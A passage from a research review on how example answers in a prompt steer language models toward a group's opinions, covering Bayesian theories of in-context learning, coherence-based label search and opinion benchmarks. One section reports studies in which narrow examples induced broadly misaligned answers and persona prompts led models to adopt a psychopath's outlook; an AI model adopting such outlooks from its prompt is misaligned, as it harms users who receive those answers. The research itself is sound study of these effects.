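The equation predicted behaviour well at steering strengths that the researchers had left out of the fitting. Its predictions correlated at 0.98 with the actual probabilities from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and at 0.97 with the actual crossover points. The correlations were similar for Qwen and Gemma models, although the one for Qwen's crossover points was lower, at 0.91. The correlation was also 0.98 for a 70-billion-parameter Llama, which began to match the characters after only a few examples. The fit was weaker, at 0.87, for traits that the model already leaned towards, such as an interest in science. The equation stopped holding under very strong steering, which pushed answers towards 50–50.

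The correlations are impressive, but the test was fairly easy. The strengths left out of the fitting were mostly close to others that were included, so the equation had to fill gaps in a smooth pattern. Its constants came from the model's measured behaviour, so it could not have predicted how many examples an untested outlook would need. It also describes averages over many prompts, so the shift could come earlier or later for any one set of examples.

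A more important gap is that every label in the character prompts fitted the character. The underlying theory has a term for labels that don't fit, but the experiments never used it. They support the prediction that consistent answers build up into a sudden shift, but don't test whether two contrary answers cancel two supporting ones. That matters most for real people, whose answers are rarely so consistent.

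### Answers to unrelated questions

If examples lead a model to adopt an outlook, its answers should also change on subjects the examples don't cover. For instance, a prompt that leads a model to adopt a psychopath's outlook on business should change its answers about friendship, which would stay the same if the model had learned only a rule about business.

Research on "emergent misalignment", broadly harmful behaviour that appears after developers train a model on bad examples from one narrow field, offers a test of this idea. The researchers who first described it could not reproduce it by putting examples in a prompt, but Afonin and colleagues (2025) did so in *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning*. With 64 narrow examples, three leading models gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions between 2% and 17% of the time, depending on the model and the examples. With 256 examples,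 the rate reached 58% in the worst case.

This is strong evidence that examples can convey more than their own task, but the rates vary too much to support a general rule about how far the influence spreads. The models might have adopted the outlook of a reckless or malicious adviser, a familiar type in fiction and news, or they might have inferred that the user wanted bad answers. The second possibility is closer to a general answering tendency than to a set of values.

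Harmless examples avoid some of this ambiguity. Training a model on innocuous facts about a historical figure, without naming the figure, can lead it to answer ethical questions as that person might. *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that examples in a prompt can produce similar shifts without training. But the effect did not appear with three of the original sets of examples, which concerned German cities, Israeli dishes and the names of birds, so examples that point to an outlook don't always lead the model to adopt the rest of it.

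### Departures from Bayes' rule

The order of the answers makes no difference in the formula for two viewpoints, because a sum is the same in any order, but real models do respond to order. Kossen and colleagues found that the later of two labelling rules had more influence. Rearranging the same four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40% even in the invented setting Xie and colleagues built to suit their theory. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) had models decide whether to convict as evidence arrived over several rounds. The models came close to Bayesian updating overall, but the order of strong and weak evidence affected their verdicts, even when the prompt told them to follow Bayes' rule.

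Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, devised a stricter test. They showed each model 50 flips of a biased coin and then had it generate more. A Bayesian's estimate for the next flip should stay the same on average, because the flips it generates itself add no evidence. Most of the models stayed within the expected range over 25 generated flips, with GPT-4 the main exception, but they left it more often over 100 flips. When the test used numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

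Falck and colleagues' result rules out exact Bayesian inference in the models they tested, which are now several generations old. It is weaker evidence against the idea that a model does something close to Bayesian inference with a few dozen answers from real people. They note that small errors add up as a model keeps generating. A model with a 1% chance of going off course at each coin flip would do so at some point in 63% of runs of 100 flips. Errors don't build up this way when a model reads a fixed set of survey answers and gives one reply.

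Later studies used coin flips to measure how far models update. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) found that models broadly followed Bayes' rule and that most errors came from poor priors, such as an initial preference for heads. In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) also found errors in the updates. They showed 100 flips, one at a time, to seven Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. The models usually updated in the right direction, but small ones often stayed too close to 50–50 and large ones often moved too far towards certainty.

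Updating too strongly on the examples would be a particular problem with opinions. If six answers favour one outlook and four favour another, a good prediction should reflect the remaining doubt. A model that updates too strongly would predict answers from only one outlook, with no sign that the evidence was mixed.

A model can also identify a viewpoint correctly and then fail to use it. In one *BayesBench* task, models received film ratings from a user who belonged to one of four types. The prompt gave each type's average rating for each film and replaced the titles with codes so that knowledge of the films couldn't help. Larger models identified the user's type more accurately, but this did not reliably lead to better predictions of the user's rating for another film. Explicitly asking models to base the prediction on the most likely type sometimes helped.

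Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, separate the same two steps. Their models saw which of three flights a user had picked in each of several rounds, and had to infer how much the user cared about price, duration, stops and departure time. Without special training, the nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2 matched an ideal Bayesian's recommendation about a third of the time, as expected by chance. It matched 69% of the time after training on the user's true choices, and 84% after training on the ideal Bayesian's recommendations, including those that turned out to be wrong.

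Tsvilodub and colleagues then read estimates of the user's preferences from the models' internal numbers. The model trained on true choices held more information about the user than its recommendations reflected. Giving it the other model's internal estimates improved its recommendations, but not to the other model's level. So its own estimates were somewhat worse, and it also used estimates less effectively.

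The untrained model's failure is a reason not to assume that models do Bayesian inference whenever a prompt contains somebody's choices. Gemma may have been bad at comparing flights described by numbers, and a stronger model might do much better. But the model also had no familiar outlook to select, because a traveller who cares a lot about stops and slightly prefers early departures is not a stock character like the psychopath.

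### Viewpoints missing from training

Examples can select only a viewpoint the model already has. In the formula, a viewpoint with a prior probability of zero stays at zero whatever the examples show. The small models Xie and colleagues trained behaved this way when prompts came from unfamiliar concepts.

More examples can then increase a model's confidence without improving its answers. Suppose a person belongs to a community the model has never encountered, and their answers match outlook A on 70% of questions and outlook B on 30%. If the model knows only A and B, then after 100 answers it will have seen 40 more answers favouring A than B. With the numbers used earlier, the odds on A are about 10²³ to 1. Yet a model that always gives A's usual answer will be wrong about this person 30% of the time, and all its errors will concern the opinions that set the community apart from A.

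Real models probably have more options than this. They may be able to combine parts of familiar outlooks, such as strict views on family duties with relaxed views on drugs, even if no group in the training text held both. Xie and colleagues suggest that a model might similarly handle a new concept in language by pairing known meanings with known grammar in a new way. A model could then adopt the views of a community that combines familiar ones in an unusual way, but it would find it much harder to adopt judgements that rest on a distinction it has never encountered.

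A model doing Bayesian inference could also give some prior weight to a vast number of possible rules, including many that nobody in its training text followed, rather than selecting from a short list. Learning an unfamiliar person's standard from examples would then also be a Bayesian update, but a slower one, because each unusual rule would start with a tiny probability. On that view, task recognition and task learning differ in how much evidence the model needs, and the practical question is whether a person or group can supply enough answers.

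## Consistency and accuracy in a group's example answers

When a group has few recorded answers, a language model could guess the rest for use as demonstrations. Mahbub and colleagues tested this on two opinion surveys. The guessed answers steered a model about as well as the groups' real answers did, although many of the guesses were wrong. Sets of answers that were just as accurate but less internally consistent worked less well. The researchers concluded that the consistency of a group's example answers matters more than how many are correct.

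That result is easier to explain if demonstrations mostly bring out what the model had already learned about the group. If they taught the model what the group thinks, wrong answers should teach it wrong things.

### Searching for labels that fit together

The guesses came from internal coherence maximization. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) introduced this method in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* as a way to get a base model to do a task, such as checking solutions to maths problems, without human labels. They assumed that the right labels make one another easier to predict. For example, if most people in a country want equal rights for women at work and in marriage, they probably want girls to go to school too.

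The method measures this by hiding each label in turn and checking how probable the model finds it, given all the others:

mutual predictability = Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples).

Suppose there are four labels, and the model gives each a probability of 0.9 given the other three. The natural logs of these probabilities sum to about −0.4. If one label is out of place, its own probability might be 0.2, and it might lower the others to 0.7. The sum would then be about −2.7.

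A set of identical labels can also score well, since each is easy to predict from the rest. Wen and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty for contradictions, such as marking two different answers to the same maths problem "true":

score = α × mutual predictability − number of contradictions,

where α sets the balance between the two parts. When the task was to compare chatbot responses, the search almost always ended in identical labels without the penalty.

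A hundred true-or-false labels can form about 10³⁰ different sets, so the method can't check them all. It improves one set step by step:

1. It gives random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
2. It picks an example and proposes the label that the model finds most probable given the others.
3. It fixes any contradictions that the new label creates.
4. It keeps the change if the score rises. If the score falls by d, it keeps the change with probability exp(−d/T).
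5. It lowers T, the "temperature", and returns to step 2.

With the settings in Wen and colleagues' paper, the temperature starts at 10 and cools to about 1.3 after 1,000 steps. The search has a 61% chance of accepting a change that lowers the score by 5 at the start, and a 2% chance after 1,000 steps. Accepting some bad changes early on helps the search move from a fairly consistent set of labels to a better one that looks very different. Mahbub and colleagues also ran the search from several random starting points and kept the set with the highest score.

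The search uses no human answers, so the labels can contain only what the model already knows. Wen and colleagues showed this limit with a deliberately impossible task. They decided that the better of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun, but told the model only to judge which poem was better. The search did no better than guessing. It could be just as hard for the search to find a community's unusual preferences.

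Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a theory of why the search works when it does. They argue that the supervision the method seems to lack comes from the training text. They prove that a guarantee on worst-case accuracy is strongest when the model is as close as possible to the process that produced the right answers. The guarantee can become worthless for questions unlike anything in the training data. Applied to opinions, the theory suggests that the search should work for groups well covered in the training data and could fail badly for others.

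### The design of the experiment

Mahbub and colleagues used four datasets. GlobalOpinionQA has survey questions with answers from many countries, and they used 13 of these countries. OpinionQA has questions from Pew's surveys of Americans, whom they divided into Democrats, Republicans and Independents. Persona-Tailoring has pairs of chatbot responses, and in place of groups of people it has four styles that users might prefer, such as concise and factual or empathetic and conversational. OvertonBench asks for open-ended answers to US political questions, and another language model rates how well each answer represents a political group.

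The researchers turned the surveys into true-or-false tasks. In one item, the question of whether women should have equal rights with men is followed by the claim that most Brazilians would answer "should", and the model has to judge whether the claim is true. For most tests, the researchers divided the items into four parts, drew examples from three and tested on the fourth, rotating which part they used for testing.

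The researchers used the base version of Llama 3.1 70B to infer the labels because it may preserve a wider range of values. The post-trained version answered the test questions. They compared four conditions: no examples, examples with inferred labels, examples with gold labels, and examples with labels as accurate as the inferred ones but less coherent.

In the last condition, the researchers randomly changed the labels inferred by the search until they predicted one another less well but the share of correct ones was the same as before, within half a percentage point. Suppose the search infers ten labels for Turkey and gets eight right, and both errors make Turks seem more religious than they are. After the changes, the two errors might instead be about trade and care for the elderly, which have little in common. The researchers averaged the results over five sets of changed labels.

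### Equal accuracy, different results

The model scored almost the same with inferred labels as with gold ones. On GlobalOpinionQA it scored 71.7% with inferred labels, 71.2% with gold labels and 63.9% without examples. On OpinionQA the corresponding scores were 81.9%, 81.0% and 69.5%. Scores were slightly higher with gold labels on the other two datasets, at 79.2% against 78.7% on Persona-Tailoring and 4.44 against 4.29 on OvertonBench's five-point scale.

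On GlobalOpinionQA, the inferred labels were 81% accurate on average across the 13 countries, ranging from 72% for Pakistan to 89% for Germany. Yet when the prompt had only 20 or 30 examples, they worked better than gold labels on that dataset. They also made the model less likely to give contradictory answers, such as that most Brazilians would answer "should" and that most would answer "should not".

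Mahbub and colleagues report that making the labels less coherent lowered accuracy by about eight points on each survey. They write that accuracy on GlobalOpinionQA fell back to its level without examples, but the detailed results in their appendix show a smaller drop on that survey.

| Examples in the prompt | Accuracy on GlobalOpinionQA (%) |
| --- | --- |
| None | 63.9 |
| Random labels | 61.4 |
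| Less coherent labels, as accurate as the inferred ones | 67.0 |
| Gold labels | 70.9 |
| Inferred labels | 71.7 |

According to these figures, the score fell by 4.7 points with the less coherent labels, which left about two-fifths of the gain from the inferred ones. On OpinionQA, a loss of about eight points would leave roughly a third of the gain. The paper's statement that accurate but incoherent labels carry "essentially no usable in-context signal" therefore looks too strong. The loss on GlobalOpinionQA ranged from 8.5 points in one of the four parts to zero in another.

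The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. The researchers repeated the experiment with six models from three families, and the less coherent labels did worse than the inferred ones in 23 of the 24 combinations of model and dataset. The exception was the smallest model on OpinionQA, where it performed close to chance in every condition. Wen and colleagues had already found the same effect on maths solutions, common misconceptions and chatbot responses, so it is not specific to values.

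It is harder to say why the less coherent labels did worse, because changing the labels also changed which questions had wrong answers. Inferred labels are mostly wrong on questions the model would have gotten wrong anyway. Random changes can also put errors on easy questions that the model reliably answers correctly, so the randomly changed set can have more glaring errors even though both sets have the same number. If some changes marked both "should" and "should not" as true for the same question, part of the drop in performance would come from simple contradictions unrelated to anyone's values.

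### Why random labels did harm

In the 2022 experiments by Min and colleagues, replacing gold labels with random ones usually lowered scores by less than five points, and scores were still much higher than with no demonstrations. On GlobalOpinionQA, random labels lowered the model's score by 9.5 points, leaving it 2.5 points below its score with no demonstrations.

In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues repeated the tasks on which Wen and colleagues had first tried their method, this time using examples with random labels. These examples recovered between 53% and 93% of the performance gap between no examples and many gold ones on those tasks, but none of it on GlobalOpinionQA.

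Part of the difference arises because Shrivastava and colleagues started from base models, which often handle a task badly until they see its format. A post-trained model can usually answer a true-or-false question without help. The base version of Llama scored only 54.3% on GlobalOpinionQA without examples, almost ten points less than the post-trained version, so random labels would have looked useful by comparison. If a model already knows the format, random labels add little and can still mislead it.

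The rest probably comes from the kind of task. A film review itself shows whether the writer liked the film, but a question about women's rights doesn't contain the Brazilian answer. If the prompt says that most Brazilians hold a view that conflicts with the model's predictions, that is some evidence that those predictions are wrong. Random labels supply a lot of this evidence, and it is misleading.

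A country's tendency to say yes is unlikely to explain much of the gap. Each answer option is a separate claim, and only one option per question can be the most common answer, so the share of true claims should be about the same for every country. But random labels could have changed how often the model answered "true", so shuffled labels would have been a useful check.

### Whether real answers add anything

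Mahbub and colleagues interpret their results as evidence that the model already contains the values of many groups and that coherent examples bring them out. The match between inferred and gold labels supports this, but it also leaves unclear what real answers contribute.

The inferred labels came entirely from the model, so any new information about Brazilians in the gold labels must be in the roughly one-quarter of cases where the inferred labels for Brazil were wrong. Across the 13 countries, correcting such errors did not measurably improve performance on new questions. Either the corrections were irrelevant to those questions, or the model didn't use them. Either way, the examples seem to have sharpened the model's existing picture of each country without adding much to it.

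This reading is more likely because every prompt names the country, so the formula for updating between known viewpoints would start with most of the weight on the right country. A useful test would be to put Jordan's answers under Brazil's name. If the model's answers stayed the same, it would be relying on the name, and if they moved towards Jordanian opinion, it would be using the labels.

The smaller models are a partial exception. On GlobalOpinionQA, only the 70-billion-parameter Llama scored as well with its own guesses as with gold labels. With their own guesses, the others achieved roughly half to two-thirds of the gain they got from gold labels. The real answers might have given those models new information about the countries, or might only have replaced poor guesses.

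More real answers might also have made a difference. When Shrivastava and colleagues trained models on labels for maths solutions and chatbot responses, methods without human labels did nearly as well as gold labels with about 2,000 examples. With about 30,000, gold labels added roughly ten more points, while the other methods mostly gained nothing. They suggest that a small training run mainly brings out what a model already knows, while a larger one can teach it something new. The result may not carry over to prompts, because these models learned through changes to their weights. Still, it is a reason not to assume guessed answers can replace real ones at every scale.

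It is also unclear how much the elaborate search contributes. Shrivastava and colleagues found that a much simpler method closed 83% to 100% of the gap to prompting with gold labels on the original tasks. This method used a model's predictions as examples for the next round and removed contradictions between rounds. They had trouble reproducing the full search, even with settings confirmed with Wen and colleagues. On chatbot responses, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the search had finished. Mahbub and colleagues evidently got the search to work on surveys, but they did not compare it with the simpler method.

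### Consistent labels for the wrong thing

Labels can be highly consistent with each other and still describe something other than the intended group. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, using public statements that had one label for truth and an unrelated one for political leaning. When the prompt asked an eight-billion-parameter Llama model which statements were true, most methods sorted them more by politics than by truth, including a version of the simpler approach that reuses a model's own predictions. That version avoided a similar mistake on another dataset, where the prompt asked which comments were sexually explicit and toxicity was the more obvious feature.

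Canavan and colleagues did not run the full coherence search, and their prompts did not name a group, but a search for consistent labels could go wrong in a similar way. If a model mainly associates a country with strict religion, uniformly strict answers may fit together better than the country's real ones.

Qiu and colleagues address a general version of this worry, that the search could settle on a consistent falsehood such as a conspiracy theory. They argue that the training data makes most such sets of answers improbable from the start. This is reasonable for facts that appear often and accurately in the training text, but less reassuring for a group described mostly by outsiders, because the text may repeat the stereotype.

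Their example, which they use only to explain coherence, shows another problem. Suppose 30% of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. The other 70% never use it and split evenly among four combinations of other sauces, 17.5% each. Mayonnaise for both is then the most probable combination, but it is the least popular answer to each question, because the other two sauces for each food get 35% each. A search for the most coherent pair would choose mayonnaise for both and get both majority labels wrong.

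American Independents may be a real case of this. They include people who lean towards either party, so the most consistent set of answers could be a partisan's rather than the group's most common answer to each question. The inferred labels for Independents were 76% accurate, compared with 89% for Democrats and 90% for Republicans. The majority labels may also not be very consistent with each other, just as majority votes among annotators can produce a view that nobody holds.

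### Groups the model knows less well

Accuracy rose on average, but the gains differed widely between groups. Inferred labels substantially improved accuracy for Turkey and Jordan. Nigeria and Russia showed no significant gain, and accuracy for Brazil fell. On OpinionQA, accuracy rose significantly for Democrats and Republicans but not for Independents.

The accuracy of the inferred labels doesn't fully explain this. It was 77% for Nigeria and 79% for Jordan, yet only Jordan gained much. On OvertonBench, labels for Republicans were 62.5% accurate, but the model's score for representing them rose from 2.80 to 3.88, the largest increase among the three political groups. The score for Democrats was already 4.75 without examples, so it had little room to rise.

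Mahbub and colleagues suggest that the method helps least when a group is poorly represented in the training text. To correct for this, they let the search ask for a few human answers. It first inferred all the labels as usual, then found the one that was hardest to predict from the others. The researchers replaced that label with the correct answer, fixed it in place and ran the search again. They did this once for each of the four parts of the data, which makes four human labels per country. (The experiment was a simulation, so the answers did not come from new interviews.)

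The researchers focused on Nigeria, Indonesia and Britain, the three countries with the lowest scores. They compared their method of choosing questions with random choice and with active learning, which picks the question the model answers least confidently. In each pair of figures below, the first is the percentage of example labels that were correct and the second is accuracy on new questions. The first column gives the accuracy of the labels in the main experiment.

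| Country | Labels without human answers | Hardest label to predict | Active learning | Random choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Britain | 84 | 90 / 76 | 83 / 72 | 77 / 61 |
| Indonesia | 82 | 75 / 61 | 72 / 54 | 81 / 54 |
| Nigeria | 77 | 92 / 70 | 61 / 37 | 79 / 42 |

Choosing the label that was hardest to predict led to the best accuracy on new questions in all three countries. For Nigeria, the paper reports a gain of more than thirty points from a "roughly even baseline". Those figures don't fit a final score of 70%, because a gain of 33 points would mean a starting score of about 37%, and a start near 50% would mean a gain of about 20 points. Either gain would be large for four answers.

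But the results vary too much for the comparison to be reliable. In six of the nine cases, the labels were less accurate than those in the main experiment, though in one case only slightly. Adding a correct answer cannot by itself make a set of labels less accurate, so the second search must have changed many other labels as well. The search may produce different labels on different runs, and the researchers used a single fixed random seed throughout this experiment, so they could not measure how much of the difference was due to chance.

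Choosing the three worst cases adds to the problem. If a country scored badly partly because its first search went wrong, a second search would probably do better even without human help. According to the paper's appendix, these three were also the only countries where the differences were statistically significant. Running the search again without human answers, for all 13 countries and with many seeds, would separate these effects.

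Britain is also an odd example of a poorly represented group, because there is so much British writing in English. Its inferred labels were already 84% accurate, so its low score must have had some other cause. Perhaps its examples didn't help with the particular questions in the test.

In all three countries, the labels became less coherent after the human answers were added, while accuracy on new questions rose. Mahbub and colleagues expected the drop in coherence, because the search can't replace a fixed answer with one that fits better. The result also limits their main conclusion. Coherence helps when the model's picture of a group is roughly right, but a mistaken picture can also be coherent, and correcting it may require answers that don't fit.

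A search for the least predictable labels will find only some of these mistakes. If a model has a vague picture of Nigerian opinion, its uncertainty can help identify the questions worth asking. If it has a detailed stereotype instead, its wrong answers will be easy to predict from one another, and the search will miss them.

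## How accurately examples specify a group's opinions

Mahbub and colleagues tested models on opinion surveys and scored them only on each group's most common answer. A country where 55% of people agreed with a statement therefore counted the same as one where 95% did. Examples could help a model pick the most common answer even if it still predicts the split in opinion poorly.

### The most common answer and the distribution

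Suppose 55% of a group find gambling acceptable and 45% do not. The table compares three predictions of this split. The distance is total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and real shares. It is 0 for a perfect match and 1 when the two splits don't overlap. The last column assumes that the model draws an answer at random from its predicted split.

| Predicted split | Most common answer right? | Distance from the real split | Chance of matching a random member |
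| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100–0 | yes | 0.45 | 55% |
| 55–45 | yes | 0 | 50.5% |
| 48–52 | no | 0.07 | 49.8% |

If a group splits 52–48 on a question, a prediction of 100–0 guesses the most individual answers correctly but hides the group's disagreement. A prediction of 48–52 describes the group well, but counts as an error if researchers score only the most common answer. With a split this close, the gold label itself may be wrong, because a survey of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three points.

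Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, measured total variation from groups' actual answers to questions about US politics, global issues and books. Putting all the weight on a group's most common answer gave an average distance of 0.712, while weighting every option equally gave 0.363. The 0.712 looks too high, since it implies that the most common answer had an average share of only 29%. But equal weighting came closer, as in the gambling example, where a 50–50 guess would have a distance of only 0.05.

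The result also depends on how a model expresses its prediction. Meister and colleagues tested GPT-4 in three ways. Averaged over prompts with and without examples, the distance was 0.550 for the probabilities it gave to each option, 0.278 for a string of 30 simulated answers, and 0.229 for percentages it wrote down. The written percentages were much more accurate than the probabilities, which did worse than giving every option an equal share. GPT-4 concentrated its probabilities on one or two options, and it did the same when the prompt stated exactly how often a biased coin came up heads. A study that reads opinions from a model's probabilities may therefore underestimate how well the model can predict a group's answers.

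### Online communities

In *STEER-BENCH*, Chen, He and colleagues (2025) tested whether 13 models could answer as members of particular Reddit communities. They chose 30 pairs of communities with contrasting outlooks, such as parents and people who have chosen not to have children. GPT-4o read samples of real comments and wrote demonstrations, each an open-ended question with the community's answer. It also wrote four-option multiple-choice questions and chose each community's most likely answer as the gold label.

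The researchers compared five prompts. The first contained only the question. The others added the forum's name, 12 of the community's answers on the same topic, 12 of its answers on other topics, or both the name and the on-topic answers. These are the percentages of questions each model got right.

| Model | Question only | Off-topic examples | Name | On-topic examples | Name and on-topic examples |
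| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 49.3 | 48.7 | 52.0 | 57.5 | 58.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 51.9 | 54.7 | 56.1 | 60.5 | 61.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 51.7 | 53.2 | 57.0 | 60.7 | 61.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 53.2 | 57.3 | 58.7 | 63.9 | 64.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 52.7 | 57.3 | 59.1 | 63.2 | 64.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 42.1 | 31.9 | 33.0 | 34.0 | 36.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.5 | 45.5 | 47.5 | 54.9 | 55.5 |
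| Llama 3.3 70B | 54.9 | 58.2 | 60.7 | 64.3 | 64.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 48.0 | 46.6 | 51.1 | 53.7 | 55.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 52.9 | 32.3 | 56.3 | 51.1 | 51.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54.3 | 53.6 | 62.0 | 60.2 | 59.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 31.6 | 26.1 | 31.4 | 30.6 | 31.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 54.5 | 58.5 | 60.9 | 62.9 | 63.1 |
| Average | 49.7 | 48.0 | 52.8 | 55.2 | 55.9 |

(Two of the on-topic figures differ from the paper's summary, which gives 43.2% for Llama 3.1 8B and 64.2% for Mistral. Both lie outside the range of those models' results on individual subjects. The table uses 54.9% from another of the paper's tests for Llama, and a weighted average of the subject results for Mistral.)

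About 50% is a better baseline than the 25% expected from random guessing. The same questions were used for both forums in a pair, so if their answers always differed, a model that didn't know which forum to represent could not average more than 50%. Some models scored slightly above 50% when given only the question, which means the forums sometimes shared an answer.

For Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o mini and the four larger Qwen models, adding on-topic examples to the question raised the score by 8 to 11 points. Adding the group's name instead raised it by 4 to 6 points, and adding off-topic examples raised it by 2 to 5. Adding both the name and on-topic examples raised the score by less than a point more than the examples alone, so the two mostly conveyed the same information.

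The small gain from off-topic examples is evidence that a dozen answers don't reliably lead a model to adopt a community's whole outlook. If they did, a liberal forum's answers about guns should have helped a good deal with a question about immigration, but naming the forum helped more. This comparison is uncertain because the captions on the prompts printed in the paper seem to be swapped. As captioned, the prompts with off-topic examples also named the forum.

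On-topic examples had a large advantage because GPT-4o wrote both the demonstrations and the test questions from the same samples of comments. One demonstration asked why some people would rather meet a bear than a man in a forest, and a test question asked how people in the same discussion compared bears with men. The best score, 64.6%, is low for examples this close to the test questions. Doubling or tripling the number of examples hardly changed the results.

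The name worked better than on-topic examples for both Claude models. Chen and colleagues suggest that Claude may already have learned more about the forums in training. They attribute DeepSeek-V3's near-chance scores in every condition to a lack of English training text. But DeepSeek-V3 handled English survey questions well in other research, so a fault in how it returned its answers seems more likely. A similar fault may explain Claude 3.5 Haiku's 20-point drop with off-topic examples.

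The paper puts human experts at 81%, more than 15 points above the best models. That figure appears to be a Cohen's kappa of 0.815 between GPT-4o's labels and the combined answers of four people, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance. On evenly balanced two-way questions, that kappa would mean about 91% agreement. The people also chose between two options instead of four. People familiar with the forums probably represent them better than these models did, but the test was too different to show how much better.

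### Examples that show how a group divides

A demonstration's label can be a whole distribution, such as "55% acceptable, 45% not acceptable". Meister and colleagues compared prompts that asked a model to answer as a named group, such as Democrats, with prompts that also gave the group's real distributions on the five most similar questions. The examples improved predictions for every model except GPT-3.5. They also helped human volunteers, who did the same task for the US politics and book questions.

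Models can predict a group's opinions inaccurately when the prompt only names the group. One set of questions asked people how likely they were to read each of 235 books. When prompts named Democrats without giving examples, models predicted on average that 13% would answer "very unlikely" and 25% "very likely". The real figures were 33% and 12%. Adding examples brought the predictions much closer to these figures.

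But the models may not have learned which books Democrats like. Five distributions with many "very unlikely" answers would show that most people don't plan to read most books, which is a general tendency in how people answer. Shuffling the distributions among the example books would distinguish these two possibilities, but the study didn't do this. Both models and volunteers were also worse at adjusting to a group's taste in books than to its political opinions.

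Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, ran a similar comparison on the World Values Survey, which asks people in dozens of countries about politics, religion and ethics. Their alignment score takes account of the order of the answers:

alignment = 1 − (average number of steps that answers must move) / (number of options − 1).

On a four-point scale, a prediction that puts everyone one step too high scores 0.67, and one that puts everyone at the wrong end scores 0. Total variation would treat both as completely wrong.

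The design also controls for format, because even the prompts without a country's real answers had five examples with made-up distributions. The researchers told the model to use these only as a guide to layout. They tried each kind of prompt in English and in the language of the country's survey. The table gives alignment, multiplied by 100 and averaged over eight models, for eight of the ten countries they tested.

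| Country | English, no name | English, name | Local language, no name | English, name and real examples | Local language, name and real examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| China | 81.2 | 83.6 | 83.7 | 86.0 | 87.7 |
| Germany | 84.1 | 86.1 | 86.1 | 85.8 | 89.0 |
| Japan | 84.2 | 85.3 | 86.4 | 86.7 | 87.8 |
| South Korea | 84.6 | 85.9 | 85.4 | 86.1 | 87.9 |
| Vietnam | 80.9 | 81.5 | 83.7 | 83.3 | 86.6 |
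| Brazil | 85.4 | 87.1 | 87.0 | 88.2 | 88.6 |
| Argentina | 86.0 | 86.8 | 86.7 | 88.6 | 88.3 |
| Chile | 88.1 | 89.1 | 88.7 | 89.9 | 90.0 |

Compared with the country's name alone, real examples raised scores for seven of these countries by 0.1 to 2.4 points and slightly lowered the score for Germany. GPT-5, the newest model in the test, gained at most 1.1 points and lost about a point or more for Germany and South Korea. Five example distributions evidently added little to what GPT-5 already associated with a country's name.

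Liu and colleagues' averages support a narrower claim than their conclusion that changing the language works better than existing methods. Using the local language alone beat naming the country and giving English examples only for Germany and Vietnam, by less than half a point each. The local language did help when combined with examples, except for Argentina. Many countries speak Spanish, so a Spanish prompt gives the model less information about which one to represent.

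The language probably works partly as another way of naming the group, since most Vietnamese text comes from Vietnamese people. It may also help that a model reading the translated questions is answering the same questions the respondents did, since a translation can differ slightly in meaning from the English version.

### Choosing the examples

Five answers can't cover a group's opinions, so their effect depends on which five are in the prompt. Choenni and Shutova (2025), in *Self-Alignment*, tested several ways of choosing the examples. They used fill-in-the-gap statements, such as "Religion is _ to me", which Arora, Kaffee and Augenstein had written from World Values Survey questions, and took a country's majority answers as labels. When an eight-billion-parameter Llama model was given each of 237 statements ten times, at least one of its answers differed from the US majority's on 117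 of them. With five examples worded similarly to the statement being tested, its answers improved on 73% of those 117 and got worse on 18%. Randomly chosen examples helped less.

Examples chosen because their wording resembles the target question often include answers that nearly answer it. One prompt about confidence in the government, for instance, included answers about confidence in the parliament, the courts and the police. Such examples are useful for filling a gap in a survey, but a correct prediction based on them is weak evidence that they conveyed a national outlook.

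The 73% also overstates the benefit. Choenni and Shutova tested only statements on which the model had made a mistake, and some of those would have improved by chance. For example, a model that gives the majority answer 95% of the time will make at least one mistake in 40% of sets of ten answers, and its next set will be perfect 60% of the time. Repeating the prompts without examples would have shown how much of the improvement was luck. The study also didn't test prompts with only the country's name, so it doesn't show whether examples worked better than the name alone.

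Another weakness of choosing examples by wording is that every group gets the same ones with different labels. In *SPICA*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2025) argue that the best examples for a group are those on which its members agree and have strong feelings. Their 544 American participants belonged to four groups: religious Democrats, non-religious Democrats, religious Republicans and non-religious Republicans. Participants rated five kinds of chatbot response, including a refusal, a plain factual answer and an opinion, to mostly contentious questions.

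SPICA calculates stability and contrast from these ratings. Stability is high when members give the same response similar ratings. Contrast is high when individual members rate some responses much higher than others. If everyone in a group gives a refusal 1 out of 5 and an opinion 5, both are high and the example is informative. If everyone gives both responses a 3, stability is high but contrast is zero, because nobody prefers either response. If half the group prefers the refusal and half the opinion, contrast is high but stability is low, and the example doesn't show a shared preference.

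The system combines these with the similarity of the texts to predict how badly an example's ratings will fit a new question:

predicted mismatch = w₁ × text distance + w₂ × stability + w₃ × contrast + c,

where the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ and the constant c are fitted separately for each group. It then picks the examples with the lowest predicted mismatch. On the questions that the researchers used to tune the weights, the average mismatch fell from 1.60 to 1.42 with responses written by GPT-4o.

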